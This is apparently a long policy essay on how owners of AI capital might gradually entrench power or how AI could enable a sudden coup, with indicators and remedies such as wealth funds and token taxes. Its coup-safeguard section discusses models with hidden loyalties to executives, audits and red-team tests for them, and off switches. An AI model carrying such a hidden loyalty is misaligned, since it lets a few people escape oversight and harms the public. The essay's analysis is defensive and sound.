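The labour share measures the loss of income from work more directly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. This series can't be compared directly with Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% for the United States, because labour-share measures cover different parts of the economy.

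Labor's share of income has fallen to a record low, but most of the decline came before language models were in wide use. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Some of the decline may also come from how statisticians treat software and the income of self-employed people. AI would be a more convincing explanation if the share began to fall much faster, and fell most in the industries that had automated most.

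Jobs for young people should decline sooner, because Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. The 19% employment gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found for 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fits this prediction well. However, Wu found in September 2026 that unemployment among recent graduates had not spiked.

Both findings can be right. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 graduates would normally have gone into exposed jobs such as programming. If employers hire 19% fewer of them, 38 have to look elsewhere. If 28 of those find other work, 10 are left unemployed, which raises the whole group's unemployment rate by one percentage point. Some might instead go back to university or take jobs that don't need a degree, and neither would count as unemployment.

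Factors other than AI may also explain part of the gap. Technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made them more cautious about hiring. If AI is the main cause and Drago and Laine are right about the order of events, the gap should spread to workers in their late twenties and thirties. If it closes when interest rates fall, AI was probably not the main cause.

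### Spending on education

States will probably cut school funding if they stop expecting a return on their people's skills. OECD governments spend roughly a tenth of their budgets on education, a slightly smaller share than in the mid-2010s. But many of them have fewer children to teach and more pensioners to support, and the pandemic temporarily raised other spending, which reduced education's share.

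Spending per pupil is a better measure. If the number of pupils fell by 10% and the school budget by 5%, each pupil would get nearly 6% more, even though education's share of public spending had probably shrunk. Comparing spending per pupil with GDP per person would also correct for rising wealth.

Even this measure would be a better sign of neglect than of unaccountable rule. Oman's government greatly expanded its schools without letting people vote it out, and a rich elite could pay for excellent schools in a country it controlled completely. A sharp fall in spending per pupil would support Drago's more pessimistic forecast, but steady spending would not rule out entrenchment.

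### Who owns the chips and the companies

Ownership of AI capital is harder to track because companies rarely publish how much computing power they have. One standard way to measure concentration is to square each owner's share and add the squares. With five equal owners, the result is 0.20. If one owner had 60%, like the merged company in Hadshar's scenario, and four others had 10% each, it would be 0.40.

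No official statistic shows how close any country is to that point. Chip production is already extremely concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. But a chip supplier does not control how its customers use them, so concentration among the companies that run AI matters separately.

Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to fall because training a model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little. But Hadshar notes that more companies could compete at the frontier if developers come to rely less on training and more on giving a model extra computing power while it works.

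Share prices are a more current but less reliable measure. In 2025, Nvidia became the world's first company worth $5 trillion (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). By October 2026 it was worth about $6 trillion, up from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026).

A high share price reflects investors' hopes as well as a company's power. The network-equipment maker Cisco briefly became the world's most valuable company in 2000, then lost more than four-fifths of its value. Pension funds and small investors also own Nvidia shares, so its growth does not necessarily put more wealth in the hands of a few people. The share of all AI capital owned by the hundred richest families would be a more informative measure, but nobody publishes it regularly. As a benchmark for how far concentration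 still has to go, Hadshar points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

### Political spending by AI companies

American companies must disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the combined total at $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the difference between that total and the companies' figures to accounting methods.

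Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its spending has since risen as much as fortyfold. But Meta spent $5.1 million in that quarter of 2023. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The AI companies may simply be catching up with other large technology firms.

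They also had more to lobby about. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) mentions proposed rules on data centres and the release of new models, and a government decision in June to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying disclosure does not show whether a company got what it wanted, or even which side of a bill it was on.

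How cheap lobbying is for these companies should worry people more. If Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, as Reuters' source said, it spent about one dollar in every 7,700 on federal lobbying. It could spend a hundred times as much with little difficulty.

Election spending was far larger. Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received much of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had raised $80 million through its group Public First Action, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

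NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. We can infer little about the effect of the money from these results, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats.

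Close contests are more informative, and their results were mixed. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost his primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

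Voters were also turning against the industry. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. These results are good evidence that tech money could not control American elections in 2026, although Democrats did well nationally for other reasons too.

Some details are less reassuring. AI money funded both networks, so even the campaign for stricter regulation depended partly on an AI company. Leading the Future also concentrated on primaries, spending $27.38 million on them, and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Few people vote in primaries, so each dollar may have more influence there. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means that opponents can usually block it with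 41 senators.

After Bores lost, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million because so many OpenAI staff objected to his donations. A company that had replaced its staff with AI would not face this pressure, so whether anyone can still make donors back down is a better warning sign than how much they spend.

### Governments that rely on a few suppliers

A government is dangerously reliant on a supplier when essential services would stop if the supplier withdrew and nobody else could take over in time. No standard statistic measures this, but counting contracts gives a rough idea. By that measure, the US military has spread its risks. In 2022 it divided a large cloud-computing contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, after dropping a plan to give the work to one company. In 2025 it signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

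Several contractors could all depend on the same chips or data centres, and a ministry might have four AI suppliers but only one that could run its payment system. A count of suppliers would therefore be less useful than knowing how many weeks each essential service could run without its largest supplier, and whether officials had ever practised switching. A government could measure this itself, though it might keep the results secret because an enemy could use them.

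A government's dependence on AI companies also has to be weighed against its power over them. If the US government could stop the launch of a leading company's model in June 2026, the company still needed the government's goodwill. Entrenchment would look more likely if a government repeatedly backed away from such decisions because it could not risk losing a supplier.

### Why the gradual signs are harder to act on

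None of these measures has a level at which a country stops being accountable. Norway, for example, is one of the world's most democratic countries, and its corporate tax share is more than twice the OECD average. People may disagree about the early signs of a coup, but once soldiers surround a parliament, everyone has a reason to act at the same moment. Gradual entrenchment may never provide such a moment, so each opponent may wait for others to move first.

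Every step can also be lawful. Planning a coup is a crime, but a company can legally automate its offices, buy more chips or support a candidate. Many of these steps also benefit someone. A hospital that replaces its billing department with AI may treat more patients, and its managers have no reason to ask what would happen if every employer did the same.

Living standards may rise while people lose influence. London Loves Business' *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries* (2026) reports that real wages rose in 35 of 38 OECD countries in 2025, which is some evidence against mass displacement so far. But wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, as in Korinek's model, and generous grants could keep people comfortable afterwards. A government that warned of lost influence would be asking voters to give up visible gains to prevent a harm that most of them had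 not felt.

False alarms are also common. Suppose that each of the seven signs had a 20% chance of moving in the worrying direction in any given year for reasons unrelated to AI. If the signs moved independently, at least one would do so in 79% of years, but four or more would in only about 3%. Several signs moving together would therefore be much stronger evidence than one moving alone. In real economies, though, the signs are not fully independent, because a single recession could cut hiring, tax receipts and school budgets at once.

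Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The OECD published its final tax figures for 2023 in December 2025, a delay of about two years. If robots multiplied as fast as in Laine's story, officials would be relying on figures that described a completely different economy from the current one. By the time the figures were clear, workers might no longer be able to strike, and officials might need the owners' help to interpret the data.

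The two kinds of warning also overlap. Like Drago and Laine, Forethought thinks coups could become easier once a government no longer depends on its citizens economically. It adds that job losses could cause the kind of upheaval in which coups are more likely.

None of the seven signs measures accountability itself, so the most useful test of gradual entrenchment may be whether a government can still tax or regulate the largest owners when they object. That test is imperfect because owners who expected to lose might accept small defeats and fight only the laws that threatened their control.

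| | Gradual entrenchment | Sudden seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Owners of AI capital and officials who depend on them | A head of state, military leaders or the executives of a leading AI company |
| Duration | Years or decades | Hours to weeks, possibly after years of preparation |
| Legality | Mostly lawful | An open breach of the constitution, though lawful steps may prepare for it |
| Visible event | Possibly none | Armed forces take over the government, or a leader dissolves parliament |
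| Best indicator | Whether governments can still tax or regulate the largest owners against their wishes | Whom military and government AI systems must obey, and who can check them |
| Main source of error | Mistaking ordinary changes in taxes, jobs or share prices for lost accountability | Missing hidden loyalties or secret capabilities |

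## Where gradual entrenchment and sudden seizure could be stopped

Governments could lose the power to tax or break up the largest owners of AI capital, so the timing of a remedy matters almost as much as its content. Some remedies have to come while most people still earn their living from work and can use it to bargain. Others make sense once labour income is falling, and a few would have to remain effective after it has gone. Safeguards against a coup need different timing, because the risk of a coup depends far more on what AI can do than on how many people have jobs.

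### Acting early or waiting for visible harm

Drago and Laine want safeguards early because workers' power to demand them shrinks as automation spreads, and political movements take years to build. They expect the worst outcome if a society both notices and undergoes full automation within a single election cycle.

The opposite view is that voters rarely act on a forecast. The United States created Social Security in 1935, after years of mass unemployment. In 2026, break-ins by AI agents helped to prompt a wave of state laws on AI safety, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The laws addressed safety because hacking was the harm people could see, and nobody could point to comparable damage from concentrated ownership.

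Both views can be right. Suppose workers' bargaining power falls steadily from 100% to zero during the transition, while the share of voters who want action rises steadily from zero to 100%. If the chance of winning a safeguard is proportional to the product of the two, it peaks halfway through and stays above three-quarters of its peak for the middle half of the transition. That period lasts ten years in a twenty-year transition but only one year in a two-year transition, and that year might not include a national election.

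Waiting could also produce the wrong remedy. Drago and Laine expect small AI accidents to change little, but they think a mass-casualty attack by terrorists or a rogue AI would lead governments to centralise control. They cite the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that governments tend to keep the powers they gain in a crisis. The disasters that make voters act fastest may therefore lead governments to take emergency powers, which would help someone planning a coup and do nothing to spread ownership.

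As a compromise, *Position* suggests passing its tax on AI use early but applying it only once AI profits or growth reach a set threshold. This would give voters time and avoid taxing a young industry. But nobody would benefit until the tax applied, and few people would fight for a payment they had never received. Oman's public services, by contrast, outlasted the rebellion partly because people already used them.

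### While most people still earn their living

Drago and Laine's programme has three parts, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means making AI disasters less likely without putting one authority in charge of AI. Companies that make DNA to order would screen requests for dangerous sequences, cities would test wastewater for new pathogens, and AI would rewrite the old, insecure software behind much physical infrastructure. Governments would fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. Each disaster averted would also remove an argument for confining strong AI to a single government project.

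The defences have to be ready before the models they defend against, and a country might not learn they were inadequate until somebody attacked. If the defences came late, the government would have to choose between restricting strong AI and accepting the risk.

Diffusing AI means building systems that strengthen individuals. Drago and Laine want tools that people direct, models that a small business can train on its own knowledge, and cheap open models that anyone can download. They worry about a system that costs $20,000 a year, which an employer could afford as a replacement for a skilled worker but the worker could not. People who earned more with AI could buy a stake in the AI economy before their own work lost its value.

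How long this could last is uncertain. In April 2025, Drago and Laine extrapolated a trend in which the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. They concluded that it would be almost seven years before AI could do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the wait would be about four years. Drago and Laine point out that AI may take longer to master less clearly defined jobs, but the window has probably narrowed.

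They also want a law that stops AI systems from owning assets, running companies or sitting on boards. That would keep a person in charge of every company, but it would not affect how many people were in charge overall. The nine owners in the fifteen-year sketch could obey it without giving anything up.

Competition law would address the number of companies more directly. A government could block mergers, or separate the businesses that make chips, run data centres and train models, so that no supplier could threaten to shut down the tax office. But court cases take years and can fail to produce a breakup. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020, won a ruling in 2024 that the company was an illegal monopolist, and failed in 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. Breaking up a company may not reduce its owners' wealth either. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard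 Oil in 1911, John D. Rockefeller kept shares in all the successor companies and grew richer as the shares rose in value. Competition law is therefore better at reducing dependence on one supplier than at reducing concentrated wealth.

### Public ownership of AI shares

A public wealth fund would give citizens a claim on AI capital before that capital earned most income. Hill and Menke report in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's Sam Altman and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have all proposed funds that would hold AI companies' shares. Under Altman's plan, six companies would give the government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the original shares each year would empty the fund in ten years and raise about $1.4 trillion if the shares gained 10% annually. That comes to roughly $410 a year for each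 of 340 million Americans.

Sanders's bill would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put that stock in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund is meant to pay dividends to the public and help pay for housing and other needs. If the tax covered Altman's six companies, the fund would start with about $8 trillion. Withdrawing 3% a year, as Norway's guideline allows, would provide about $700 per person annually.

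Hill and Menke consider both plans far too small for the government's future needs and want a permanent, self-renewing fund. But they measure the plans against today's budget. If AI replaced most labour and made the six companies ten times as valuable, the same 3% from Sanders's fund would provide about $7,000 per person. The percentage the public owns therefore matters more than what that stake is worth now. A one-time tax would also take nothing from a company founded five years later.

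Public ownership would also give the government a reason to protect the companies. A government with $8 trillion in AI shares would lose $800 billion if a strict new law cut their value by a tenth. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, raises the possibility that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking insurance against regulation. Norway limits this conflict of interest by investing its oil fund only abroad.

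If the fund's shares carried votes, whoever appointed its managers could gain control of the leading AI systems. If the shares carried no votes, existing owners would stay in charge, much as Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes with well under a fifth of its shares.

Giving AI shares directly to citizens would avoid having a single public manager control them, but people might sell them. Russia gave almost every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992. Many quickly sold theirs for cash, and a few businessmen accumulated much of the country's industry. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid transition as a warning about how oligarchs form. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this, though they would then work more like a pension than property.

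### While labour income is falling

As wages shrink, so does the revenue that governments can raise from them. *Position* uses a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{R}{Y}=\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

$R$ is revenue from taxing labour, $Y$ is GDP, and $\alpha$ here is capital's share of income, so $1-\alpha$ is the labour share. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ measures how much less people work when the government takes more of their pay. If it is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, labour taxes can raise at most about 46% of GDP. If the labour share drops to 10%, the maximum drops to 9.5%. Under these assumptions, once the labour share fell below about 41%, labour taxes could no longer raise the 34.1% of GDP that OECD governments collect from all taxes. Even at a 41% share, raising that much would require a tax rate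 of over 80% on labour income.

*Position* proposes filling the gap with a surcharge on the use of AI models. At a 10% rate, a provider that billed a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. The government where the customer lives would collect the tax, so a company could not escape it by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies would receive revenue too.

Providers would have reasons to cheat. They could split the same text into fewer tokens in their reports, secretly switch to a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden reasoning that users never see. *Position* therefore makes the cloud company that runs the model responsible for keeping records and checking them in up to three stages:

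1. The cloud company tries to verify the number of tokens from outside the model.
2. If that fails, the provider pays a standard rate based on average use of similar models, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes.
3. If that fails too, auditors examine how the model generated its output.

Neither of the first two stages is reliable yet, so *Position* concedes that a government introducing the tax now would need the third, which requires access to company secrets. *Position* would apply the same duties to the AI companies that run their own clouds, so these companies would be checking themselves.

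The token tax's biggest gap is its exemption for business use. *Position* proposes taxing only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. If an insurer replaced 1,000 clerks, who earned $50,000 each, with AI that costs $10 million a year, the US government would lose about $7.7 million a year in payroll tax, plus the clerks' income tax. A 10% token tax would recover $1 million of this if it applied to the insurer, but with the exemption it would recover nothing. *Position* presents robot taxes as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but the exemption would preserve that bias wherever the customer is a business.

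Falling prices would shrink the revenue further. *Position* favors a token tax over a tax on computing operations because a more efficient model would incur less computing tax for the same work. But a token tax set as a percentage of the price would also raise less for the same work as prices fell. If competition cut the price of a job from $1 million to $77,000, about a year's decline at recent rates, a 10% tax on it would fall from $100,000 to $7,700.

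A company could also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own chips. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips and hardware that reports how companies use them. It also expects opposition from the United States, which has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services. It proposes that groups of countries, such as the European Union, act together. The tax might help pay for schools during the transition, but it would not change who owned AI capital.

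### Why a basic income gives little leverage

The effect of a basic income on bargaining power depends on when it starts. While employers still need people, it would strengthen workers, because strikers could hold out for longer. After labour income had gone, people would have no work to withhold and would depend on whoever could stop the payments.

Alaska's oil dividend shows how weak a claim to a payment can be. The state constitution protects the capital of the oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution did not guarantee the dividend. A candidate who promised to restore the full dividend won the governorship in 2018, but legislators did not fully fund it. Alaskans could not get the old formula back, even though most had jobs and all adult citizens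 could vote.

A grant would give people more security if they could turn some of it into property. Drago and Laine hope that recipients would use it to start businesses, but they also forecast that AI would found most companies. Saving the money in a broad investment fund may therefore be more realistic.

### AI for courts, legislatures and the press

Officials would need strong AI of their own to judge what companies told them. Forethought recommends giving legislators from several parties, auditors, journalists and others the same access to AI that the head of state and AI executives have. With such access, the courts in the Horizon cases could have used an AI system independent of Fujitsu to look for faults in Fujitsu's software.

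Access to an AI model may not be enough to help legislatures, because the best results could require huge amounts of computing power. Legislatures also have to want the help. In 1995 the US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions for over two decades.

Drago and Laine also want faster courts and legislatures, since a government that used AI could act long before a judge heard the case. But slow procedures also give opponents time to notice a bad law, so preparing evidence faster would carry less risk than voting faster.

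### After labour income has gone

Once people could no longer strike, a constitution might protect them better than an ordinary law. Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions require governments to meet basic needs. Citizens could then sue a government that cut their income, and a party with a small majority could not repeal the requirement.

South Africa's constitution already gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing. In 2000 its Constitutional Court ruled for Irene Grootboom and other homeless people because the government's housing programme made no provision for those in desperate need. But a ruling helps only if officials carry it out, and Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

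Constitutions can also change quickly. Hungary's governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with about 53% of the vote in 2010, and adopted a new constitution the following year without opposition support. Making amendments harder would guard against this, but it would also protect any property rights in the document, so owners could use the same barrier to stop voters from breaking up their holdings.

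A guarantee would be strongest if citizens won it early and if its enforcement did not depend on the government's goodwill. Courts could, for example, order an independent fund to pay people directly. Whoever controlled the police and army would still have to respect the order. If they did not, a constitutional guarantee would protect people little more than the Chinese leadership's promise about its population in Laine's story.

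For the long run, Drago and Laine propose AI agents that each work for one person and depend on that person's judgement and local knowledge. The agent would earn its user an income, which the state would tax. This would address the cause of the intelligence curse, since the government would again earn more when its citizens did. But if agents worked better without users, companies would prefer agents without users, and only the law could keep people involved.

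Drago and Laine offer little for countries that are already dictatorships. They expect such countries to succumb to the intelligence curse and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants protections in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, a point that could come while most people still have jobs. Many of its proposed rules are meant to replace the restraint that human soldiers now provide. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general would need many officers to cooperate. Alternatively, large groups of machines might act only if several officials approve, possibly with a court able to veto the decision.

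More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and that only human troops should deal with an uprising. It also suggests an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

Training AI to obey the law raises the question of who interprets the law. A single committee could stage a coup if every military system deferred to it, while a system that used its own judgement might exploit a loophole nobody had anticipated. Forethought recommends testing systems on a huge number of unusual cases before an army relies on them.

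Auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies would divide development among separate teams and have several people review the code. They would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that any later tampering could be detected. A test team would try to plant a hidden loyalty and see whether anyone noticed.

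Inside companies, the main danger comes from senior executives, who can demand exceptions for themselves. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends monitoring how staff use AI and restricting access to versions that follow any instruction. Forethought also recommends independent boards and protection for whistleblowers. A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, though doing so might alert people to the plan. The leader could not, however, remove a contract condition that another party enforces.

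These measures should be easier to agree on than a tax on AI wealth. Almost any powerful person could be the victim of someone else's coup, so even politicians and executives have reasons to want protection. The owners of AI capital have a reason to oppose the tax, because they already know they would pay it.

### Where one danger increases the other

Some measures help against both dangers. If an army and the ministries buy from several suppliers whose systems use different underlying models, a hidden loyalty in one model reaches only part of the government, and no single company can shut down every service. A ban on firing at citizens would protect protesters under a lawful but unaccountable government as well as during a coup. Audits for hidden loyalties might also uncover the biased advice in Hadshar's story about Apex AI.

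AI that obeys the law does much less to stop gradual entrenchment than sudden seizure, because most of the steps in gradual entrenchment are legal. It might even protect the owners by enforcing property rules they helped write. Stronger company boards would also be less effective against gradual entrenchment, since they mainly answer to shareholders.

| Measure | Against gradual entrenchment | Against sudden seizure | Main drawback |
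|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Helps the government switch | Limits the reach of a hidden loyalty | Higher costs |
| Strong AI for courts, legislatures and press | Helps them check owners' claims | Helps them detect a plot | More people could misuse it |
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Little effect on lawful steps | Strong protection if it works | Disputes over what the law means |
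| Taxes on AI | Pay for services and grants | Little direct effect | The state comes to depend on AI income |
| State takeover of AI companies | Curbs private fortunes | Makes a coup easier | Officials gain unchecked control |
| Wide release of strong models | Weakens dominant companies | Reduces exclusive access | Helps terrorists and hackers |

The aims of preventing gradual entrenchment and preventing sudden seizure conflict most sharply over a state takeover of AI development. Forethought argues that a single national project would make a coup easier because no rival would know enough to find hidden loyalties in its AI systems, the project would have little commercial reason to share its best systems, and every ministry and military unit would depend on it. If a government centralised AI anyway, Forethought recommends letting several organisations sell access to the resulting models and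 having courts and legislators oversee the project. A government worried about private fortunes could take a minority stake in the AI companies without merging them.

Taxes on AI could create the condition Drago and Laine fear, in which the state no longer needs its people's earnings. Paying AI income directly to citizens and then taxing them would preserve some of the state's reliance on their income. But the state would still control the payment, so a government could in practice collect the money first and decide later how much to share.

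Releasing AI widely would spread power, but it would also make it easier to misuse AI for hacking or biological weapons. 80,000 Hours also warns that wide sharing has dangers. Forethought proposes treating each ability differently. Governments and companies would share AI for political strategy widely, give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and restrict weapons research to projects that several public bodies oversee. Wide release also conflicts with the token tax, because the more people run open models at home, the more closely a government would have to monitor chips to collect the tax.

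Even competition law can hinder safety. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Fierce competition may prevent companies from slowing down together, but if they set common rules, they could use them to keep out newcomers.

### What existed by late 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers safety but does not address ownership. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. Each company would have an internal team to test these controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

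The accord is voluntary. It sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The companies also promise that their technology will behave "as intended". This is a weak protection against a coup, because a model with a hidden loyalty to a chief executive would be doing what the executive intended. The independent board committee could offer more protection if its members learned what executives were doing and had the power to stop them.

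State laws have gone further on audits. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. In late October, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. These measures could build up the auditing profession that Forethought's checks for hidden loyalties would need. Like the accord, they concern how companies manage risk, not who owns the companies. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

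The plans that would change ownership were still proposals, except for one that a company made for itself. According to The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a "public benefit fund" and to add another 2% for every 50% that the company grows above a baseline. The article is a hostile opinion piece published shortly after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The fund could support charities or pay particular groups directly, but it could not pay for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic could still change the details, and potential recipients would have no legal right to the money.
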